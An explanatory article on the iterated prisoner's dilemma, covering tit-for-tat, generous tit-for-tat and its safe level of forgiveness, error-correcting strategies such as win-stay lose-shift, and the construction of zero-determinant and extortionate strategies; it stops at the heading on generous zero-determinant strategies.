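# Generous tit-for-tat and zero-determinant strategies: do they sustain cooperation among learning agents?

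## What is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and how is a strategy for it written down?

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. In any single round, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more when both cooperate than when both defect. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use the game to study how cooperation can last between parties who cannot sign a binding contract. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Generous tit-for-tat does the same, except that it sometimes cooperates after the other player defects. Zero-determinant strategies are a wider family, and a player who uses one enforces a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. How well any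 of these strategies sustains cooperation depends a good deal on whether and how the other player learns.

### One round

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later gave it its name and its story. The police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each can stay silent, which counts as cooperating with the other suspect, or testify, which counts as defecting. Four letters stand for the possible payoffs, with X's payoff first in each cell:

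| | Y cooperates (C) | Y defects (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **X cooperates (C)** | R, R | S, T |
| **X defects (D)** | T, S | P, P |

R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation to defect and S the "sucker's payoff" of a lone cooperator. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. By defecting, X gets T instead of R if Y cooperates, and P instead of S if Y defects. Defection therefore dominates, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

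The repeated game also requires 2R > T + S. Otherwise, two players could do at least as well by taking turns defecting as by always cooperating.

Two sets of payoffs recur in the literature. The standard set is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which Press and Dyson (2012) call the conventional values in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. The other comes from the donation game, a simpler special case in which a cooperator gives up c and the other player receives b. With b = 3 and c = 1, mutual cooperation gives each player b − c = 2.

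| | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard payoffs | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

In the donation game, defecting raises a player's payoff by exactly 1, whatever the other player does. With the standard payoffs, it raises the payoff by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector. Because of this difference, a result proved only for the donation game may not hold for every prisoner's dilemma.

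### Many rounds

Repetition alone does not rescue cooperation. If both players know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Defection in the last round is then certain, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the argument runs back to the start. (Real players do not always follow it. When Flood and Dresher had the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams play a hundred rounds, the two often cooperated.)

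Most models therefore do not fix the number of rounds in advance. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) uses a continuation probability, λ, which is the probability that the players go on to another round after each one. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − λ), so λ = 0.9 means ten rounds on average. A player's payoff per round is the sum of the payoffs from every round, each weighted by the probability of reaching that round, divided by the expected number of rounds.

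Suppose Y plays tit-for-tat and the payoffs are the standard ones. X earns 3 per round if it always cooperates. If it always defects, it earns 5 once and 1 from then on, which averages 5 − 4λ per round and is less than 3 when λ exceeds 1/2. If it defects every other round, it earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which averages 5/(1 + λ) and is less than 3 when λ exceeds 2/3. Because tit-for-tat responds only to X's last move, no other pattern does better than the best of these three. So when λ exceeds 2/3, a player who cares only about its own payoff should cooperate with a tit-for-tat player. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, both thresholds are c/b = 1/3.

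Much of the mathematical work uses the limit as λ approaches 1, where payoffs are measured by their long-run average per round. For most pairs of strategies, this average does not depend on the opening moves.

In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) recalls the folk theorem of game theory, which says that if the game is repeated enough times, a very wide range of outcomes can occur in equilibrium, provided that both players get more than P. Mutual cooperation is one of these outcomes. But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by changing alone. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach, so predicting that requires looking at particular strategies and how players come to adopt them.

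### Strategies as four numbers

A memory-one strategy depends only on the outcome of the last round, which is CC, CD, DC or DD, with the player's own move first. It consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating next, one for each outcome.

| Strategy | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
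| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | q | 1 | q |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff (R or T) and switches after a bad one (S or P). It therefore defects again if it defected while the other player cooperated, and it cooperates after mutual defection. Tit-for-tat does neither, because its choice depends only on the other player's last move. Such strategies are called reactive and are defined by two numbers, the probability p of cooperating after the other player's C and the probability q of cooperating after D. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0. Generous tit-for-tat also has p = 1, but its q is above 0 and is called its generosity.

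Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory gives a player no advantage over a memory-one opponent in the indefinitely repeated game. If X remembers only the last round, then for any strategy of Y's, however long its memory, some memory-one strategy would have given both players the same long-run result. The theorem covers one pairing at a time. Because the equivalent memory-one strategy depends on X's strategy, a player who meets many different partners may still benefit from remembering more.

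### Why tit-for-tat became famous

Tit-for-tat owes its reputation to two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. For the tournament that Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, described, he recruited entrants mainly from among experts in game theory. Fourteen programs and one that moved at random played each other in 200-round games. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport had submitted, was the simplest program in the field and came first. Axelrod published an analysis and invited new entries, 62 programs came in, and tit-for-tat won again. It did so without ever outscoring a partner, which it cannot do: it never defects first, and it only pays back. It won on totals, by drawing cooperation out of many different opponents. How much this proves about tit-for-tat in general is less certain, since the totals depended on who else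 had entered. A more forgiving rule, tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament had anyone submitted it; in the second it did clearly worse than tit-for-tat, because some of the new entrants took advantage of its patience. (The original programs still run, and *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) used them to replay the event.)

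### From two strategies to two payoffs

We can calculate how two memory-one strategies fare against each other without simulating a tournament. The outcome of the last round determines each player's probability of cooperating, and these probabilities determine the chances of each outcome in the next round. The game is therefore a Markov chain with four states, one for each possible outcome of a round.

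The order of the letters is easy to mix up because each player lists its own move first. If X cooperates and Y defects, the round is CD for X and DC for Y, so in the next round X uses the second of its four numbers and Y uses its third.

Take X to be a tit-for-tat player, (1, 0, 1, 0), and let Y be an occasional defector with the vector (1/2, 1, 1, 1). After mutual cooperation Y defects half of the time, and after anything else it cooperates. From CC, X cooperates for certain and Y with probability 1/2, so the next round is CC or CD with equal chances. From CD, X retaliates and Y cooperates, which gives DC. The other two rows follow in the same way, with all outcomes in X's order:

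| Last round | next CC | next CD | next DC | next DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| CD | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DC | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the long run each outcome takes up a fixed share of the rounds. These shares form the stationary distribution, v, and one more step of the chain leaves them unchanged. Reading down the columns of the table gives four equations:

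- v(CC) = ½ v(CC) + v(DC)
- v(CD) = ½ v(CC)
- v(DC) = v(CD) + v(DD)
- v(DD) = 0

The shares must also add up to 1, so v(CC) = 1/2, v(CD) = 1/4, v(DC) = 1/4 and v(DD) = 0. Each player's payoff is an average weighted by these shares. With the standard values, X earns ½ × 3 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 5 = 2.75 per round, and Y earns ½ × 3 + ¼ × 5 + ¼ × 0 = 2.75.

By defecting, Y averages a quarter of a point less per round than the 3 it could have had by cooperating. Each time Y defects, it gets 5 and then 0 when X retaliates, which is less than the 3 + 3 it would get from two rounds of mutual cooperation. This is the condition 2R > T + S. The players tie because a tit-for-tat player returns each defection one round later, so CD and DC are equally common over a long game.

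The same Y does much better against an unconditional cooperator. Only CC and CD occur, with shares 2/3 and 1/3, so X's payoff falls to 2 and Y's rises to about 3.67. Y exploits X in the sense that matters for reciprocity, because it keeps X's payoff below the mutual-cooperation payoff R and earns more than X does.

The method can fail to give a single answer when strategies contain only zeros and ones. Two tit-for-tat players who both open with C cooperate forever and earn 3 each per round. If both open with D, they earn 1 each forever, and if one opens with C and the other with D, they alternate and average 2.5. All three patterns are stable, so the chain has no single stationary distribution. The distribution is unique when every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so modellers often add a little noise. Nowak, for example, keeps every probability at least a small distance from 0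 and 1, and in many of his simulations that distance is 0.0001.

### Two kinds of error

Noise can also mean mistakes by the players. In an implementation error, a player intends one move but makes the other, and both players see the move that was actually made. In a perception error, a player makes the intended move, but the opponent misreads it and responds to a move that was never made.

The four numbers can account for both kinds of error. If a player carries out the wrong move with probability e, a cooperation probability p becomes e + (1 − 2e)p. At e = 0.01, tit-for-tat becomes (0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01). If a player instead misreads the other's move with probability e, it mixes two of its own numbers. After CC, for example, it uses the CC entry with probability 1 − e and the CD entry with probability e. Both errors produce the same vector for tit-for-tat, but they can produce different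 vectors for other strategies. For example, misreading has no effect on a player who always defects, while carrying out the wrong move makes that player cooperate with probability e.

When two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating, a single error of either kind starts the alternating pattern worth 2.5, which generosity repairs.

### Three ways an opponent can adapt

So far both strategies have stayed fixed. "Learning" can mean any of several different ways a player might change its strategy, and a result about one may not hold for another.

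**Copying successful players.** In Nowak's model, strategies spread through a population by imitation. An individual either switches to a random strategy, which represents mutation, or picks another member as a possible role model. It copies the role model with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms, Δ is the role model's lead in payoff per game, and β, the intensity of selection, sets how much that lead matters. The probability is always 50% when β = 0, but a lead of one point raises it to 73% when β = 1.

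An agent that learns during play changes its behaviour while the game continues. For instance, a simple reinforcement learner becomes more likely to repeat moves that have scored well. A language model that reads the record of earlier rounds before choosing its next move can also adapt during play, without any change to its weights.

An agent that **retrains between games** plays a whole repeated game with one strategy and then revises it. In the model of McAvoy and colleagues, a "selfish learner" considers a small change to its strategy and adopts it only if the new strategy would earn more against the partner's current one.

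An agent that learns during play or between games is a naive learner if it tries to raise its own payoff and treats the other player as a fixed part of its environment. Press and Dyson call such an opponent an "evolutionary player", which can mislead because they mean a single player improving its own score, not a population. A player engages in opponent shaping when it chooses its behaviour for its effect on what the other player learns.

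If a copier replaced the unconditional cooperator above, who earns 2 against the occasional defector's 3.67, it would compare the two scores and probably adopt the occasional defector's strategy. A naive learner in the same position would compare its own options instead. If its search were wide enough, it would find that always defecting earns 5 in every round, because this opponent cooperates after every outcome except mutual cooperation.

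## How does generous tit-for-tat repair mistakes, and how much should it forgive?

Suppose that two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and that X, who means to cooperate in round 2, defects by mistake:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | C | D (error) | C | D | C | D |
| Y | C | C | D | C | D | C |

Y retaliates in round 3, but by then X is cooperating again, because X copies what Y did in round 2. X then retaliates for the retaliation, and the two keep taking turns defecting until another error ends the pattern. Both return to cooperation if the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, but both go on defecting if the player due to cooperate defects by mistake.

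### Cooperation in the long run

Let p′ and q′ be a player's chances of cooperating after the other's C and D once errors are included. When both players use the same reactive strategy, both cooperate in the same share of rounds, x. A player cooperates with probability p′ after the other's C, which occurs in a share x of the rounds, and with probability q′ after D, which occurs in the rest. So x = p′x + q′(1 − x), which gives

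x = q′/(1 − p′ + q′).

With a 1% implementation error:

- Two tit-for-tat players have p′ = 0.99 and q′ = 0.01, so x = 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5.
- Two generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) players with q = 1/3 have p′ = 0.99 and q′ = 0.01 + 0.98 × 1/3 ≈ 0.337, so x ≈ 0.337/(0.01 + 0.337) ≈ 0.97.

With the standard payoffs, each tit-for-tat player earns 2.25 per round, the same as if both players chose their moves by coin toss. Each generous tit-for-tat player earns about 2.97.

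The figure for tit-for-tat is e/(e + e) = 1/2 at any error rate e. Making errors rarer, say one in a million moves, only delays the decline. Molander (1985) pointed out in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise, and he proposed some unconditional generosity as the remedy.

The figure depends on mistaken defection and mistaken cooperation being equally likely. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, show that two players who almost follow tit-for-tat can average any payoff between P (mutual defection) and R (mutual cooperation), depending on the ratio between the two errors, however small the errors are. If mistaken defection is nine times as likely as mistaken cooperation, each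 player cooperates in only 10% of rounds.

Generosity shortens the chain of retaliation. At q = 1/3, each defection provokes another with probability 2/3, so a single error leads on average to two further defections (2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 and so on). At one error per hundred moves, this makes about three defections per hundred, so the pair cooperates about 97% of the time. If players instead misread 1% of moves, they cooperate about 98% of the time, because a GTFT player also forgives some of the cooperative moves it misreads as defections.

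### How much generosity is safe

A player who forgives everything is an unconditional cooperator, so generosity must have a limit. Suppose X plays GTFT, and Y knows this and wants to maximize its own long-run payoff. X looks only at Y's last move, so Y needs to consider only two alternatives to steady cooperation.

Y can defect for a single round, either once or every other round. It then gets T instead of R, a gain of T − R. When Y cooperates again in the next round, X retaliates with probability 1 − q, and Y gets S instead of R. The defection does not pay if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

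T − R ≤ (1 − q)(R − S), or q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

Y can also defect in every round. X then cooperates with probability q each time, so Y averages qT + (1 − q)P. This is no better than R if

q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

The greatest safe generosity is the smaller of the two limits:

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

With the standard payoffs, q can be at most 1/3 to deter a single defection and at most 1/2 to deter constant defection, so X should forgive no more than 1/3 of defections. The limit for a single defection is lower because defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector. If X raises q to 0.4, constant defection earns Y 2.6 per round, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, but alternating between D and C earns Y 3.1 and reduces X's payoff to 2.1.

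Núñez Rodríguez and Neves trace this formula to Molander, who compared payoffs in pairs without modelling a population. (His strategies were mixtures rather than reactive strategies in the strict sense.)

The table below shows the benefits and drawbacks of different levels of generosity under the standard payoffs. The cooperation rates assume a 1% implementation error, but the payoffs in the table are calculated without errors.

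| q | Cooperation between two GTFT players | Payoff of an opponent who alternates D and C | Payoff of an opponent who always defects | GTFT player's payoff against constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 50% | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 1/3 | 97% | 3.00 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 98% | 3.25 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 99% | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

A little forgiveness provides most of the benefit. Raising q from 0 to 0.1 increases cooperation by 42 percentage points, and raising it further to the limit set by the formula adds only five or six more. A player who expects to meet many defectors therefore has good reason to keep q well below that limit.

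Molander wrote that generosity need not expose a player to the risk of exploitation, but it is "safe" only in the sense that an opponent seeking its own highest payoff has no reason to defect. If the opponent defects anyway, a GTFT player with q = 1/3 earns 0.67 per round and the defector earns 2.33 (last two columns). The defector would have done better by cooperating, yet it still keeps the generous player far below R and earns more than three times as much. Against tit-for-tat, it would have gained only in the opening round. The bound gives little protection against an opponent that wants to outscore the other player, or one that has not yet learned that cooperating earns more.

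### A simpler rule for the donation game

In the donation game the two limits coincide, since both equal 1 − c/b. A more direct argument gives the same answer for any reactive strategy. When Y cooperates, it pays c now. In return, X's chance of cooperating in the next round is p instead of q, and X's cooperation is worth b to Y. So cooperating pays Y only if

b(p − q) > c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and p = 1, this requires q < 2/3. At exactly q = 2/3, Y earns 2 per round whatever it does, so GTFT with this q is a zero-determinant strategy. With the standard payoffs, the cost of cooperating depends on the other player's move, so Y has to check the temptation to defect against each move.

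Errors weaken the link between what Y does and what X does next. If X carries out the wrong move at rate ε, the difference between its two probabilities shrinks from p − q to (1 − 2ε)(p − q), and the greatest safe generosity becomes

q = 1 − c/(b(1 − 2ε)).

At a 5% error rate, the limit on generosity falls from 0.667 to about 0.63. If X also misreads 5% of Y's moves, the factor applies twice and the limit falls to about 0.59. Y's own errors don't change the limit, because they reduce the cost and benefit of trying to cooperate in the same proportion. X should therefore be slightly less generous in a noisier game, even though there are more mistakes to forgive. When b = 3 and c = 1, even strict tit-for-tat gives Y no reason to cooperate if X makes implementation errors more than a third of the time.

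### From defectors to generosity

The bound shows what deters a rational opponent, but not whether generosity would become common. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied that question in 1992 in *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations*. According to Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, Nowak and Sigmund drew 99 reactive strategies at random and added one close to tit-for-tat, with p = 0.99 and q = 0.01. All 100 began with equal shares of the population, which then changed according to the replicator equation. Under this equation, a strategy's share grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below.

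At first the strategies closest to always defecting drove down nearly all the others. The near-tit-for-tat strategy then began to spread and seemed about to win. Much later it declined, and the strategy closest to p = 1 and q = 1/3 displaced everything else. With the standard payoffs used, this was the strategy nearest to Molander's limit.

The payoff formula that Núñez Rodríguez and Neves use explains the order of events. Each row gives what one strategy earns per round against the strategy at the head of the column:

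| | Always defect | Near tit-for-tat | GTFT, q = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 1.00 | 1.04 | 2.33 |
| **Near tit-for-tat** | 0.99 | 2.25 | just under 3.00 |
| **GTFT, q = 1/3** | 0.67 | 2.95 | 3.00 |

Defectors thrive at the start because a random collection of strategies contains many that always cooperate. Once these are gone, defectors mostly meet each other and earn about 1 per round. Against defectors, near-tit-for-tat players earn only 0.01 less per round than a defector would, and they earn 2.25 with each other. In a population of just these two types, near-tit-for-tat therefore spreads once it makes up about 0.8% of players. GTFT loses much more to defectors and needs a third of the population before it can grow at their expense, so it can't spread until near-tit-for-tat has removed them. It then easily replaces near-tit-for-tat, because it earns 2.95 against near-tit-for-tat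 players, who earn only 2.25 against each other.

The result of one run with 99 random strategies may depend on which strategies were drawn. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves therefore proved results for populations containing only defectors, near-tit-for-tat players and generous players, with small errors. With the standard payoffs, a sufficiently generous strategy with q below about 1/3 can take over the whole population from a range of starting mixtures. When q is between about 1/3 and 1/2, defectors can still die out, but near-tit-for-tat survives alongside the generous players. In both ranges, the outcome depends on the starting mixture, and a population made up almost entirely of defectors stays that way.

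The replicator equation in the 1992 experiment also introduced no new strategies after the start. When mutation keeps supplying them, generosity may not win permanently. In a population where everyone cooperates, forgiving too much barely lowers a player's payoff, because there is hardly anything to forgive. Errors can even make it profitable. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and a 1% implementation error, an unconditional cooperator earns 1.96 per round against a GTFT player with q = 1/3, while another GTFT player earns 1.94. The unconditional cooperator does better because it never retaliates and so never provokes further retaliation.

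Defection becomes worthwhile again as unconditional cooperators accumulate. With the standard payoffs and no errors, a defector earns 2.33 from a GTFT player and 5 from an unconditional cooperator. Once more than a quarter of the population cooperates unconditionally, the defector's average exceeds the 3 that cooperators earn. Nowak found the same weakness in his recent simulations of the donation game, where a cooperative period typically ends because the reciprocators have drifted towards being too lenient. Keeping q within the bound deters defectors, but nothing keeps it there while everyone is cooperating.

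### Repairs that do not rely on chance

GTFT stays unpredictable by forgiving at random, but Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, point out that public policy rarely allows for randomness. A state, for example, would have trouble justifying random responses to treaty violations. Several deterministic strategies also recover from mistakes, and they differ in which errors they correct and how much an opponent can exploit them.

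A win-stay, lose-shift player switches moves only after getting S or P. Suppose two such players, X and Y, are cooperating and X defects by mistake. X gets T and defects again, while Y gets S and switches to defection. Both then get P and switch to cooperation, which resumes two rounds after the error. The same sequence follows if X misreads a cooperative move as defection, so the strategy repairs both kinds of error.

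In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) ran larger simulations with mutation and were surprised to find that win-stay, lose-shift did better than tit-for-tat. They called it Pavlov, a name David and Vivian Kraines had used in 1989. Pavlov corrects mistakes, and it also exploits unconditional cooperators. After defecting against one by accident, a Pavlov player gets the temptation payoff T and keeps defecting. This stops unconditional cooperators from accumulating, as they can in a GTFT population, where their spread lets defectors return.

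Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against a constant defector. After getting P it switches to cooperation, gets S, and switches back, so it cooperates in every second round. With the standard payoffs, the defector averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the same as for mutual cooperation, while the win-stay, lose-shift player averages 0.5. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hutter, 2023) therefore counts win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, among the strategies that cooperate well with copies of themselves but fail to make cooperation an opponent's best reply. In the donation game, the defector averages b/2, which is less than the mutual-cooperation payoff of b − c only if b is more than twice c.

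**Contrite tit-for-tat** tracks each player's standing. A player loses its good standing by defecting without justification and regains it by cooperating once. Defecting against someone in bad standing is justified, so the defector keeps its standing. A contrite player defects only when its own standing is good and the other's is bad. So when X defects by mistake, Y retaliates once while X cooperates to regain its good standing, and both cooperate from then on.

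Contrite tit-for-tat depends on both players agreeing about who was at fault. If X misreads Y's cooperation as a defection, X retaliates, believing it is justified, but Y sees the retaliation as unprovoked. The two then alternate defections, as two tit-for-tat players would. A constant defector gains nothing against a contrite player after the first round. But because a contrite player makes amends even to someone who never retaliates, it does not stop unconditional cooperators from spreading.

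Yi and colleagues used a computer to search deterministic strategies for one that restores cooperation with a copy of itself, does better than an unconditional cooperator when it meets one, and can't be exploited repeatedly by any opponent. No strategy that remembers only one round met all three requirements. Of the 65,536 that remember two rounds, four did, and these differed only in how they respond when both players make a mistake at once. Only one of the four, tit-for-tat with anti-tit-for-tat, also recovers from that case.

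A player who uses it normally plays tit-for-tat. After noticing its own mistake, it does the opposite of the other player's last move until cooperation returns, or until the other player has defected twice in a row while it was cooperating. If X makes the mistake in round 1, two such players proceed as follows:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | D (error) | D | C | C |
| Y | C | D | D | C |

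X's second defection helps repair the mistake, because if X had gone straight back to cooperating in round 2, Y's retaliation would have started the usual alternation of defections. X then cooperates in rounds 3 and 4, and Y, which has played tit-for-tat throughout, cooperates again in round 4.

Only X's own mistake can trigger this routine, so Y cannot exploit it. Y may gain once by defecting while X is making amends, but X then returns to tit-for-tat. If Y always cooperates, X keeps doing the opposite of Y's last move after a mistake, so X continues to defect and gains from it.

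In a test against the 16 deterministic strategies that remember one round, the new strategy took over nearly the whole population from 99.3% of the starting mixtures. The test did not include GTFT, which is not deterministic. The new strategy also handles misreadings poorly. A misreading restarts the alternation, which then continues until a wrong move happens to end it, so the strategy needs misreadings to be much rarer than wrong moves.

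The next table compares the strategies, with the standard payoffs in the fourth column.

| Strategy | After a wrong move | After a misread move | Payoff of a constant defector | Profits from unconditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Alternation | Alternation | 1.00 | No |
| GTFT, q = 1/3 | Recovers by chance | Recovers by chance | 2.33 | No |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Recovers in two rounds | Recovers in two rounds | 3.00 | Yes |
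| Contrite tit-for-tat | Recovers in two rounds | Alternation | 1.00 | No |
| Tit-for-tat with anti-tit-for-tat | Recovers in three rounds | Alternation | 1.00 | Yes |

The two strategies that recover from misreadings are also the two that give most to a constant defector. A player who cannot tell a real defection from an imagined one has to let some of both pass. (In a noisy tournament that Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod ran in 1995, generous and contrite tit-for-tat did well and win-stay, lose-shift did badly.)

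All of this assumes that the players move at the same time. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) shows that win-stay, lose-shift can no longer correct errors when players take turns. The study compared 26 simple deterministic strategies in the donation game with b = 3, c = 1, a 5% error rate and 100 moves per player. Two win-stay, lose-shift players earned about 107 points each, two tit-for-tat players about 105, and two Forgiver players about 175. Forgiver answers a defection with one defection and then cooperates again, whatever the other player did in the meantime.

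A constant defector earned about 148 points against Forgiver, so here too it did worse than Forgiver does with a copy of itself. But the Forgiver player lost 36 points. In a very long game at this error rate, Forgiver can keep defectors out only if the benefit of cooperation is at least about 2.3 times its cost.

A longer memory is another way to limit how much an opponent can exploit forgiveness. Hutter's Longterm TFT begins as tit-for-tat and counts how often the opponent defects after Longterm TFT has cooperated. Once it has cooperated at least five times, it overlooks defections as long as their number is less than two standard deviations above what errors alone would produce. With 5% errors and 400 rounds of cooperation, errors would produce about 20 defections, and Longterm TFT tolerates up to 28. Over 40,000 rounds, they would produce about 2,000, and it tolerates up to 2,087. An opponent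 can therefore add eight deliberate defections in the shorter game and 87 in the longer one, but their share of all rounds falls from 2% to about 0.2%. GTFT remembers only one round, so it is as likely to forgive the thousandth defection as the first. Longterm TFT's advantage depends on having the error rate, which Hutter's tests assume is available from the start. Otherwise, the strategy would have to estimate it from how often intended and actual moves agree.

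## How can one player fix the relation between both players' payoffs?

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a GTFT player who forgives two thirds of defections fixes the other player's average payoff at 2 per round, whatever that player does. Press and Dyson showed in 2012 that this is a special case. A player can choose its four probabilities to enforce a linear relation between the two long-run payoffs that the other player cannot break. The relation can favour either player.

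### Switches between cooperation and defection cancel out

Write X's memory-one strategy as (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄), and subtract 1 from the first two entries:

p̃ = (p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄).

Each entry is now the change in X's probability of cooperating from one round to the next. After CC or CD, X has just cooperated, so the probability goes from 1 to p₁ or p₂. After DC or DD, X has just defected, so the probability goes from 0 to p₃ or p₄. For tit-for-tat, p̃ = (0, −1, 1, 0).

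Over a long game, the average of p̃ is zero. Akin, in *The iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gives a short proof, which he credits to Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund:

1. Let x(n) be the probability that X cooperates in round n. The expected value of p̃ in round n is x(n + 1) − x(n).
2. When we add up these differences over the first N rounds, everything cancels except x(N + 1) − x(1).
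3. That number lies between −1 and 1, so dividing it by N gives an average that shrinks to zero as N grows.

In other words, X has to switch back to cooperation as often as it switches away from it, give or take one switch. If v again stands for the long-run share of each outcome, then

(p₁ − 1)v(CC) + (p₂ − 1)v(CD) + p₃v(DC) + p₄v(DD) = 0.

We can check this against the earlier match between tit-for-tat and the occasional defector. The shares were 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, and −1/4 + 1/4 = 0.

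The proof assumes nothing about Y, who may remember the whole game or change strategy in every round.

### From moves to payoffs

Write S_X and S_Y for the payoffs of X and Y in a single round, and s_X and s_Y for their long-run averages. Suppose X chooses its probabilities so that, with the same three constants α, β and γ after every outcome,

p̃ = αS_X + βS_Y + γ.

The left side averages zero, so the right side does too:

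αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0.

Tit-for-tat is the simplest case. With the standard payoffs, S_X − S_Y is 0, −5, 5 and 0 after the four outcomes, which is five times tit-for-tat's p̃. A tit-for-tat player therefore enforces equal average payoffs, s_X = s_Y. Ueda (2020) points out in *Tit-for-Tat Strategy as a Deformed Zero-Determinant Strategy in Repeated Games* that the two players' payoffs also have the same distribution. Because CD and DC are equally common, X gets payoffs of 5 and 0 as often as Y does.

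Press and Dyson derived the general result differently, in a way that gave zero-determinant strategies their name. A determinant is a number calculated from a square table of numbers, and it is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another. Press and Dyson wrote the long-run average of αS_X + βS_Y + γ as one determinant divided by another. In the numerator, the second column is p̃, which X alone controls, the third depends only on Y's strategy, and the fourth lists the values of αS_X + βS_Y + γ after the four outcomes. If X makes p̃ equal to the fourth column, the numerator is zero whatever strategy Y uses.

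This derivation has a gap because the determinant in the denominator can also be zero. Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, discussed the problem with a reader and found that it arises when two tit-for-tat players meet. In that case, the long-run shares depend on the opening moves. Akin's proof doesn't divide by this determinant and covers this case too.

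### Building an extortionate strategy

A convenient way to design a ZD strategy is to start from the relation X wants, s_X − κ = χ(s_Y − κ), and set

p̃ = φ[(S_X − κ) − χ(S_Y − κ)].

The line passes through the point where both players earn κ, and χ is the ratio between the two payoffs' distances from κ. The scale factor φ does not affect the line, but it must be small enough to keep all four probabilities between 0 and 1.

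An extortionate strategy has κ = P. Suppose X wants three times as much of the surplus over mutual defection as Y gets. With the standard payoffs, the relation is s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1), and the calculation runs as follows:

| | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's payoff | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Y's payoff | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1) | −4 | −13 | 7 | 0 |
| Divided by 26, which gives p̃ | −2/13 | −1/2 | 7/26 | 0 |
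| X's probability of cooperating | 11/13 | 1/2 | 7/26 | 0 |

The last row adds the 1 back to the first two entries. Any divisor that is at least 13 would work, but a smaller one would make the probability of cooperating after CD negative. Press and Dyson used 26, which puts φ in the middle of its range. Dividing by 13 instead gives (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0), which enforces the same relation.

If Y cooperates in every round, X defects with probability 4/26 after cooperating and cooperates with probability 7/26 after defecting. X therefore cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds and defects in 4/11. X earns (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 ≈ 3.73 per round, and Y earns (7 × 3)/11 ≈ 1.91. Their surpluses over mutual defection are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one.

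Both players' payoffs rise together along the line and are highest when Y always cooperates, which earns Y 1.91. If Y always defects, both players earn 1. Y's best reply to extortion is therefore to cooperate unconditionally, even though X then earns more than it would from mutual cooperation and Y earns less.

X can raise χ without limit, but each increase adds less to its payoff. At χ = 5, full cooperation by Y gives X 3.94 and Y 1.59. As χ grows, X's payoff approaches 13/3 ≈ 4.33 and Y's approaches 1, which Y could get by always defecting.

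### Building a generous strategy

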